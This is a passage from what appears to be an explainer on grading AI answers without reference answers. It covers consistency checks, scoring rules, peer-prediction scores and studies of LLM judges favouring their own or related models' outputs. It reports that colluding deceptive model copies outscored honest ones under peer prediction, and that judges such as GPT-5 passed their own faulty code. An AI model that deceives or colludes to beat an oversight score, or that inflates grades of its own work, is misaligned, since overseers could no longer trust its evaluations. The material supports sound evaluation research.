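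This puts an upper bound on accuracy. If the company asks 100 such pairs of questions and finds contradictions in 12, at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, so the assistant's accuracy on them is at most 94%. It could be far lower, because an assistant that wrongly gives the limit as 30 days will also answer no to the second question, and its two wrong answers won't contradict each other.

Rephrasing a question mainly tests whether the wording changes the answer. Logically linked questions are a harder test, because to stay consistent the assistant has to carry any mistake through to a different conclusion. Consistency checks also work for probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance that a project will finish on time and a 50% chance that it will finish late, the two can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. But even if the figures were consistent, they could still be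 inaccurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

An evaluator can grade a forecast by waiting to see what happens. Xu and colleagues note that forecasts suit *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they really believe. One common rule is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

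Suppose the true chance that a project finishes late is 70%, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. If the project is late, the overconfident model scores better, with 0.01 against 0.09. If it is on time, the overconfident model scores 0.81 and the other 0.49. Over many such projects, the overconfident model would average 0.25 and the accurate one 0.21.

The outcome doesn't depend on any model's opinion, so it is as independent a standard as an evaluator can get. But one outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the company may need to wait months for enough outcomes to judge it. Outcomes also can't settle questions about the past or about what someone should do.

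### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Some tasks have no test, source or outcome to check answers against, but several people have done them independently. *Peer prediction*, a method from economics, rewards people for reports that help predict what others will report. The idea is that people who looked carefully at the same thing will have noticed some of the same details. Xu and colleagues turned this into a score for written answers, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM).

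Suppose the company asks the assistant and several employees to describe what went wrong in the office move. None of the employees' accounts has to be complete or even very good. For each employee's account, the method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the assistant's account and the employee's in a standard form, so that shared style earns no credit.
2. A second model, which can be small, calculates how probable the employee's account is, word by word.
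3. It repeats the calculation with the assistant's account in its prompt.
4. The score is log Pr(*y* | *x*) − log Pr(*y*), where *x* is the assistant's account and *y* is the employee's.

Say the employee wrote that the lifts failed, and the model gives that a probability of 1 in 1,000 before reading the assistant's account. If the account mentions the lifts, the probability might rise to 1 in 50. The score is then the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the assistant wrote only that "there were some difficulties", the probability would barely change and the score would be near 0. The average score over many tasks estimates the *mutual information* between the two sets of texts, which is how much one reveals about the other.

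The theory behind the score makes two main assumptions. The first is that the assistant's account and the employee's are independent once the task is fixed, so that anything they share comes from the office move itself. The second, which Xu and colleagues admit is strong, is that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Under these assumptions, an account that is just a noisier version of another can score at most slightly higher than the other, however someone rewrites it.

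They therefore also tested the score in practice. On the students' reviews, its rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.43. A second version, which gives no credit for anything predictable from a short summary of the task, reached 0.48. GPT-4o's correlation was higher, at 0.54, but the two scores were harder to game. When reviews based only on the abstract replaced real ones, the second version's score fell by 0.57 standard deviations, and meaningless padding raised neither score.

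### When related models predict each other

Now suppose the company saves time by collecting the other accounts from a model related to the assistant. The two models may share habits and mistakes that have nothing to do with the office move, so the independence assumption fails. If both would wrongly say the expense deadline is 30 days, the assistant's answer predicts the other model's answer better than the right answer would, so it scores higher. Xu and colleagues warn that if every comparison review came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o might unfairly get the top score. Their method needs original human information, even though it doesn't need a correct reference.

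Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measured the problem among paid human labellers, some of whom may secretly copy a model's answers. In simulations, standard peer-prediction scores became much worse at detecting copiers as the number of copiers grew. The researchers therefore obtained the model's answers separately and gave credit only for agreement beyond what those answers explained. On a set of preference judgements, this raised the average AUC for detecting cheats from 0.70 to 0.85. The method worked best when the evaluator used the same model as the copiers. Even then, two sets of answers from one model had something in common that a third set didn't explain. The method also suits human labellers better than model candidates, because it removes credit for right answers that the candidate shares with the evaluator's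 model.

Unreliable models can also determine which answers score well if there are enough of them. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had models predict one another's answers, with a separate "expert" model calculating the probabilities. In theory, honest answers earn the best score if all the models start from the same expectations, or if the pool is large and varied enough. This guarantee covers a model that deceives alone, but not several that deceive together. In one experiment with four copies of the same Llama model, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A smaller expert gave better results, so the failure isn't inevitable. Honest models that share a misconception could cause the same problem.

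Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores with the right answers, which the method had not used. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the best correlation was 0.19, with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, and it became negative with larger experts. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24, and a consistency-based score never exceeded 0.15. All the correlations for individual answers look low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. Still, an evaluator should test the method on questions with known answers before relying on it.

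Robertson and Koyejo ask a judge a simpler question, whether two texts come from the same source, and score how well it tells real pairs from shuffled ones. This works with any model. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) treats scores of this kind as a model's ability minus a question's difficulty, which lets evaluators rank models from fewer comparisons. But Robertson and Koyejo point out that a candidate could raise its score by adding as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not a reader would want it.

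### The strongest standard for each kind of task

An evaluator can often combine these standards, for example by checking each factual criterion in a rubric against a document. The table lists the strongest standard usually available for each kind of task and what a good result does not establish.

| Task | Strongest standard without a reference answer | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
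| Code | Tests, or a proof against a specification that a person has checked | Inputs that the tests miss; needs that the specification leaves out |
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the one that people meant |
| Answer based on documents | A check of each claim against a fresh search of the sources | Outdated sources and missing information |
| Report, plan or other open request | Yes-or-no criteria written for that request, with sources for the factual ones | Any quality that the criteria don't cover |
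| Forecast | The outcomes of many forecasts, under a proper scoring rule | Whether the forecaster will do as well on other kinds of question |
| Review or account that several people can write independently | A mutual-information score against the human texts | Whether a point that nobody else made is right |
| Factual question with one answer and no source at hand | An unrelated judge whose own accuracy on similar questions is known | Mistakes that the judge and candidate share |
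| Question that nobody has answered and no program can check | Contradictions, to rule out some answers, then expert review | Whether the experts have missed an error |

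## Testing whether a judge favours its own model or family

Besides sharing a candidate's mistakes, a judge from the same family may favour the candidate's way of writing or reasoning even when the content is no better. *Self-preference* is the credit a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality justifies, and *family preference* is the same excess for a related model's answers. Both are hard to measure, since a judge may rank its own answers highly because they are good.

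Suppose the company is choosing between two assistants, one built on supplier A's model and the other on supplier B's. A judge from supplier A prefers assistant A's reply in 65% of comparisons. Assistant A may be better, so this result doesn't show favouritism. But if a judge from supplier B prefers assistant A's reply in only 55% of the same comparisons, the quality of the replies can't explain the gap between the judges, because both compared the same replies.

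These two figures don't show which judge is biased. If an unrelated third judge preferred assistant A in 60% of comparisons, each supplier's judge would seem to favour its own side by about 5 percentage points.

### Hold the answers fixed and change the judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to four families of models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied answers to 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge had written any of the answers it compared, so the study measures only family preference.

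An answer scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0 if the judge prefers the other and 0.5 for a tie. A family's *support* from a judge is the average of these scores. The obvious measure of bias is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three families. The corrected measure instead subtracts the other three judges' average support for the first judge's family.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive measure | Corrected measure |
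|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The naive measure mostly reflects the quality of each family's answers, and its correlation with the families' general ability was 0.95. It makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge fair, largely because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The corrected measure shows the same bias for both judges.

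The naive measure includes a family's strength, while the corrected measure cancels it out. Let *b* be how far a family's average support across all judges lies above 0.5, and let *γ* be the extra support from its own judge. Each judge's support adds up to the same total, so whatever one family gains, the other three lose between them. The family's own judge therefore gives it 0.5 + *b* + *γ* and gives the other three an average of 0.5 − (*b* + *γ*)/3. The naive measure is the difference, 4/3 × (*b* + *γ*). The corrected measure instead subtracts the average support the family gets from the other judges, 0.5 + *b* − *γ*/3, which leaves 4/3 × *γ*. Qwen's strength added 0.084 to its naive measure, while Yi's weakness took 0.080 from its own and hid the bias.

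Averaged over the four families, the corrected lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 8.4. Some of this lift arises because the other judges favour their own families. When the Qwen judge favours Qwen over Yi, Yi gets less support from outside judges, so even a neutral Yi judge would seem to favour Yi slightly. If all four judges favoured their own families equally, this effect would make up a quarter of the lift.

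Holding the answers fixed removes differences in general strength, but a Yi judge might notice real merits in Yi's answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues therefore had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges. The family effect on those pairs was almost unchanged after taking the human verdict into account. But the annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so the check could miss small differences in quality.

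The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random slips can't produce rates this high, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that the position of the answers affects the judge's choice. Awuni and colleagues counted each contradictory pair as a tie, which cancels the position effect but also hides any family preference in that pair. Among pairs with a consistent winner the lift was 21.1 points, but this is not a better estimate, because less consistent judges contribute fewer of those pairs. Across 72 versions of the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points and was always positive.

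### Newer models ranking medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle with eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and with the models' names removed. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

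The main measure, *answer rank bias*, is the average rank that the seven outside judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first than the outside judges did (95% range 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions.

In this table, the average places follow from the published mean ranks and win rates.

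| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from outside judges | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
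| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last three columns disagree because they measure different things. The win rate is the share of rival answers that a model ranked below its own, so it reflects both the quality of the model's answers and its bias towards them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but the outside judges also rated its answers the best. The larger Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of rival answers, but the outside judges placed them even lower.

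Score bias compares the score a model gave its own answer with the scores outside judges gave that same answer. It doesn't account for how strict a judge is in general. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals, so it must have marked the rivals harshly too. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

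Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers, as the main run did, seems to do little to reduce favouritism. Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 of the questions with the names shown, and the average bias was 1.15 positions, compared with 1.24 when they were hidden. The bias was also similar, at 1.26, when the judges ranked the answers to 100 questions on overall quality instead of the five criteria.

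The models also favoured their own work in longer exchanges. In 200 scenarios, each model played a doctor talking to a simulated patient. The bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions whether the judges saw two, four, six or eight turns, with no clear trend.

Ansari and colleagues report that judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average can't separate family preference from self-preference, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But if judges had ranked their sibling's answer as outsiders did, the average should be only about 0.6, assuming it counts both answers equally. The judges therefore probably favoured their siblings' answers too.

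The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so nobody knows whether the outside judges were closer to expert opinion than the models judging themselves. Each model answered every question only once, and no judging run was repeated. The study shows that the ranking depends heavily on who judges, and that the difference consistently helps the judge's own model.

### Marking criteria that a program can check

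When a judge rates its own medical answers highly, the rating might reflect a legitimate difference of opinion rather than bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) ruled this out by using criteria that a program can check. Twelve judges marked whether answers followed instructions such as using no commas, and whether pieces of code would pass particular tests.

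Their measure is the ratio of two false-positive rates. Among the criteria that a judge's own answers fail, the first rate is the share that the judge marks as met. The second is the same share for answers by models from other families. The ratio is 1 if the judge has no self-preference.

On the code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed. For programs by unrelated models, the average rate was 1.9%, which makes the ratio about 20. Most other judges also had ratios above 1, but much smaller ones, such as 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

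GPT-5 rarely fails, and a strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, which accounts for part of its ratio. But when Pombal and colleagues considered only the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still about five times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging, so this result doesn't necessarily show that GPT-5 favours its own work.

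To measure family preference, Pombal and colleagues left out the judge's own answers, which avoids the uncertainty in the medical study. GPT-5 marked tests that the code had failed as passed about 12 times as often for its relative GPT-oss-120B as for unrelated models. Both Claude judges also favoured their relatives' code, but the equivalent ratios were 1.6 and 1.7.

The evidence of self-preference was weaker for instruction following, where eleven of the twelve judges had a self-preference ratio above 1 but only two of those ratios were statistically clear. Asking judges to mark one criterion at a time produced much less self-preference than asking which of two answers was better.

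Pombal and colleagues then tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are subjective and no program could check them, so the majority vote of five models served as the standard. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. But the two Llama 4 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. Judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

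### Comparing the judge with human scores

If people have scored the same answers, a regression can separate a judge's favouritism from its general leniency. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit an equation that, leaving out some details, looks like this:

judge's score = *c* + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *λ* (if a relative wrote it)

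Here *c* is how generous the judge is to every model, *β* is how closely it follows the human scores, *γ* is its preference for its own answers, and *λ* is its preference for answers from its own family. Suppose *c* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the equation predicts that the judge will give an unrelated model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65.

Three trained annotators scored each of 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same nine models acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, at around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap in scores between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet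 was roughly the same size.

The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, judges and people favour the same features in an answer. If a judge scores tables higher than people do and also writes more of them, the regression will count this as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for one such difference, a preference for long answers, and their results hardly changed. Noise in the human scores can also look like favouritism if people miss a real difference in quality that the judge's scores reflect. Replacing the human scores with those of models from an unrelated family gave similar results, which makes that explanation less likely.

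### Whether a reference answer reduces the bias

A good reference answer should leave a judge less room for favouritism, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges' extra leniency towards their own answers was smaller when they had a human-written reference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues got a more mixed result with image captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). Twelve models that can process images each captioned 4,500 pictures, then each scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions as references and once without.

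Koyama and colleagues first put the judges' average scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness. They then measured how many standard deviations each model's score for its own captions was above the average judge's score for those captions. All twelve models favoured their own captions, with and without references. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed neither.

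Taking the references away raised self-preference in some models and lowered it in others:

| Judge | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |

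These figures depend on which other judges are in the panel. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5, which had scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions unusually low, raised Qwen's own result with references from 0.49 to 0.93. Some of the smaller changes in the table may therefore come from other judges' scores. There is still no evidence here that references reliably remove self-preference, so an evaluator who uses references should test the judge with them in the prompt.

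Some family preferences matched known training links between models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, and Koyama and colleagues attribute this to the training data and components the successors inherited.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the bias varied much more between models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Of the 20 models they tested, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 were close to neutral.

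In one test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The measure of self-preference is how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

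LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

These results depend on whether the paired answers were actually equal in quality. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to prefer the other models' answers. In a sample chosen to be difficult, people who grouped the answers by quality agreed with about 80% of the equal-or-unequal labels.

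Seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs where the gap in quality was large, and four of those did little better than guessing, so their bias figures mean little. The results are still mixed among the other 13 judges, of which six favoured themselves, five marked themselves down and two were close to neutral.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy on four of the models that favoured themselves. The judge had to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, though more than half of the improvement came from one model, LongCat.

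### Why the studies disagree

Whether a judge favours its own answers depends partly on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down on the general prompts that Yang and colleagues used. Pombal and colleagues found that it was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as other models' faulty code, but about equally strict with all models on instructions and medical criteria. These findings are compatible, since a model can miss bugs in its own code and still mark down its own writing style.

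The apparent bias also depends on whether it is measured by rank or by score. In the medical study, five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6. When answers are that close, a slight preference can move one up several places, so a bias of two or three places may not reflect a large difference in perceived quality. Terra's case also shows that the same judgments can suggest favouritism when measured by rank and harshness when measured by score.

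The standard of quality also matters, because one that shares the judge's bias will hide some of it. On the medical criteria in HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B seemed perfectly fair, with a ratio of 1.00, but the majority vote used as the standard included GPT-oss-120B itself. When Pombal and colleagues removed its family from the vote, the ratio rose to 1.26.

Models probably also differ in how much they favour their own answers. GPT judges did so in most of these tests. Llama judges often showed little self-preference or favoured other models' answers, and Llama had the smallest lift in the four-family study. But both Llama 4 models were too lenient with their own code. A judge's result in one study is therefore a weak guide to how it will behave on another task.

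### Whether judges prefer familiar text

One possible explanation for favouritism is that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likelier ones. Its answers therefore consist mostly of text it rates as probable, and models with similar training will often rate the same text as probable. A judge that rewards predictable text would then favour its own family even without recognising which model wrote each answer.

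Awuni and colleagues tested this by recording the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other models, which correspond to typical per-token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

They then added this measure to a regression that predicted the judges' choices. With controls for quality, style and length, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before they added the measure and by about 12% after. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

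We can't conclude from this that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Related models may have learned similar standards for a good answer, and those standards could make the answers both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge, without predictability causing the preference. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the quality controls missed. In this type of regression, adding a variable can also change the other coefficients, even if that variable is unrelated to the original effect.

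Pombal and colleagues found signs that predictability doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own answers. They compared only answers that were highly predictable to the judge, whoever had written them. On code, judges were still 1.5 times as likely to pass their own failed answers as failed answers from unrelated models. The comparison is rough, because a judge's own answers may be the most predictable even within that group.

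Another possible cause of the bias is that judges recognise their own answers. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess which answers were their own. On code, the ratio was 1.9 for answers the judges correctly recognised and 0.7 for those they didn't. But whatever makes an answer recognisable may also make it appealing. In the medical study, telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, which is hard to explain if knowing the author causes it.

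Researchers could settle the question by rewriting answers to be more or less predictable to a judge without changing their quality. Awuni and colleagues recommend this experiment but didn't run it.

### A test to run on your own judge

The company can test its judges on its own questions. Suppose it has three candidate assistants, built on models from families A, B and C.

1. Collect the three assistants' replies to the same 200 questions and remove anything that names the model.
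2. Choose one judge from each family, plus one from an unrelated family, D. Use the prompt planned for the real evaluation, including the reference answer if there will be one.
3. Have every judge compare every pair of replies in both orders. That takes 200 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 4,800 judgments. If both orders give the same winner, it gets 1 and the loser 0. If the orders disagree, each reply gets 0.5.
4. Check how often each judge changes its choice when the order changes. If the rate is above 50%, replace the judge.
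5. Average the marks and compare the judges within each column.

The result might look like this:

| Judge | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | **0.66** | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Family B | 0.56 | **0.58** | 0.36 |
| Family C | 0.57 | 0.49 | **0.44** |
| Family D (unrelated) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The judge from assistant A's own family gives it 0.66, which is 0.09 above the average of the other three judges. The same gap is 0.09 for assistant B and 0.07 for assistant C. Judge D has no assistant of its own to favour, and measured against it alone, the gaps for A, B and C shrink to 0.07, 0.07 and 0.04. The bias is large enough to change the decision, since judge B ranks assistant B first while all the other judges rank assistant A first.

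An evaluator can estimate how much of a lift could be chance by drawing 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculating the lifts. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for each lift. Awuni and colleagues used 194 prompts, and their ranges for single families extend nearly 3 percentage points either side, so a test of this size won't reliably detect a lift of 1 or 2 points.

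If the judge will mark single replies right or wrong, the company should compare false-positive rates instead. Say people have found 50 wrong replies by assistant A and 50 by assistant B. Judge A passes 15 of assistant A's and 8 of assistant B's. Assistant A's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the unrelated judge should mark the same 100 replies. If it passes 9 of assistant A's and 8 of assistant B's, the two sets of mistakes are about equally hard to spot, and judge A is probably favouring assistant A.

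Finally, someone who knows the expense rules should review a few dozen replies on which the family judge and the unrelated judge disagree, without knowing which judge gave which mark. If this person mostly agrees with the unrelated judge, the company shouldn't use the family judge to mark that assistant. If they mostly agree with the family judge, its higher marks may be deserved.

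## When one model writes the test, marks it or trains the candidate

The tests for favouritism keep the questions and answers fixed and change only the judge. In practice, the model used as the judge often has other roles. It may have written the questions or the text used to train the candidate, or it may be a component of the candidate. All three can make a candidate look better than it is, and some are hard to spot.

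### Each model comes first on its own test

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 build their own translation tests. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three models translated every text. Each model then scored the translations of its own texts from 1 to 6. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little text for models to learn from.

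This table shows each translator's average rank on each test, where 1 is best. The averages are below 2, apparently because tied translations share the better rank.

| Test written and marked by | Gemini's place | GPT-4.1's place | Claude's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | **1.22** | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | **1.22** | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | **1.12** |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others.

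Xu and colleagues measure a model's bias as its place on its own test minus its average place on the other two. For Claude, that is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. The result is negative because better places have lower numbers, so a more negative figure means more favouritism. (The rank bias in the medical study used the opposite sign.)

To test writing and marking separately, the researchers also had an independent program, MetricX-QE, score translations of the texts each model had written. In a third set-up, the models marked translations of texts that people had written.

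| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote and marked the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Marked only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

A model can therefore gain an advantage by writing the questions, even if something else marks the answers. When the model also marked the answers, the bias roughly doubled for Gemini, rose by a quarter for GPT-4.1 and became about six times as large for Claude.

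Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and marking compound. The first two rows show that marking adds to the bias from writing, but it is less clear that writing adds to the bias from marking. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, marking human-written texts produced more bias than writing and marking together. Xu and colleagues don't treat the third row as directly comparable because the texts differ. Still, replacing only the question writer may leave most of the bias in place.

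### How a test comes to suit its writer

One possible reason is that a model avoids texts it can't translate. The standard prompt asked for a text and a reference translation together, which could steer the model toward easier texts. MetricX gave Gemini's later translations of its own Bemba texts an error score of 8.49 when it had written the texts alone, and 2.73 when it had written them together with reference translations. The change was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89). Easier texts may also help the other translators, so these figures don't show how much advantage the writer gained.

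The other explanation is that each model writes in patterns it handles well. The bias persisted when the models wrote only the source texts, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude on Bemba. Each model's texts on different topics also resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, although the prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles.

Some of these patterns were malfunctions in which the model got stuck repeating itself, as happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, but Gemini's own translation skips the repetition and ends smoothly with "various other activities". Overall, Gemini kept the repetition in 90% of its translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, only slightly less often than the other two models, which each kept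 it in 94%. Claude never got stuck and still had the largest bias when it both wrote and marked, so repetition can't be the main cause of the bias for every model.

Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues took the 50 that least resembled the rest and the 50 that most resembled them. With MetricX marking, Gemini's bias was −0.240 on the similar texts and −0.170 on the varied ones, GPT-4.1's was −0.296 and −0.195, and Claude's disappeared on the varied texts. When the models marked their own tests, Claude's bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts and GPT-4.1's barely changed.

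### When the bias is small

These results come mostly from an unusually hard setting. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In a trial of Chinese-to-English translation, all the models scored nearly the same, which left little room for bias.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended requests for a chatbot and mark the answers. In English, Gemini's bias was −0.018 and Claude's was 0.005, which fits their description of the bias in widely used languages as near zero. But GPT-4.1's bias was −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. An evaluator working in English therefore can't assume that a model's test is neutral.

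The standard of quality is also weak because it relies on only two other models. As in the four-family study, those two models' own favouritism makes the third model's bias look larger than it is. A human ranking of the same translations would show which tests were most accurate.

A model-written test can be useful when its writer isn't a candidate. The three models ranked the weaker Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in the same order on Bemba, although GPT-4.1 showed some bias towards Qwen. The gaps between the weaker models were large. A model-written test is riskier when the candidates are close in quality and one of them wrote the test or is related to the model that did.

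### Wrong answers matter most in maths

Unlike a translation test, a maths test written by a model usually comes with an answer key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write both questions and answers. The models that took the tests included the seven that wrote them.

Because some tests are harder than others, the study divides a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-made test. Suppose a model and the group both score 60% on the human-made test, a ratio of 1. If the model scores 55% on its own test and the group averages 50%, the ratio is 1.1 and the self-bias is 0.1. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

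Yuan and colleagues then isolated three causes, changing one part of the test at a time:

| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Share in maths | Share in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, answered by the model | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, rephrased and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 18% | 11% |
| Style of the questions | Human questions, rephrased by the model | 15% | 9% |

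The formula for reference errors predicts the largest of the three effects, since a model taking its own test tends to repeat the mistakes in its key. By o3-mini's estimate, about 12% of the answers in the model-written keys were wrong. The three effects don't add up exactly to the total bias, so their shares are approximate. Some models had probably seen the human-made questions in training, which would lower their measured self-bias.

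This suggests that an evaluator with limited time should check the answers before worrying about the wording of the questions. But the automatic fixes that Yuan and colleagues tried on individual questions achieved little. They had the models combine their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the other models' answers. Mixing questions from several writers worked much better. These are the results in maths:

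| How the models made the test | Self-bias | Correlation with scores on the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One writer's questions, with all three fixes | 0.100 | 0.84 |
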